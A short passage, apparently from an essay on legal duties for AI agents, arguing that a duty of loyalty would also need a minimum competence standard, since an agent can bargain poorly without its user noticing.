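Even a perfectly loyal agent can bargain poorly without its user noticing, as in Project Deal. A legal duty would therefore need to include a minimum standard of competence, as lawyers' duties do, and someone would have to pay for agents that met it.
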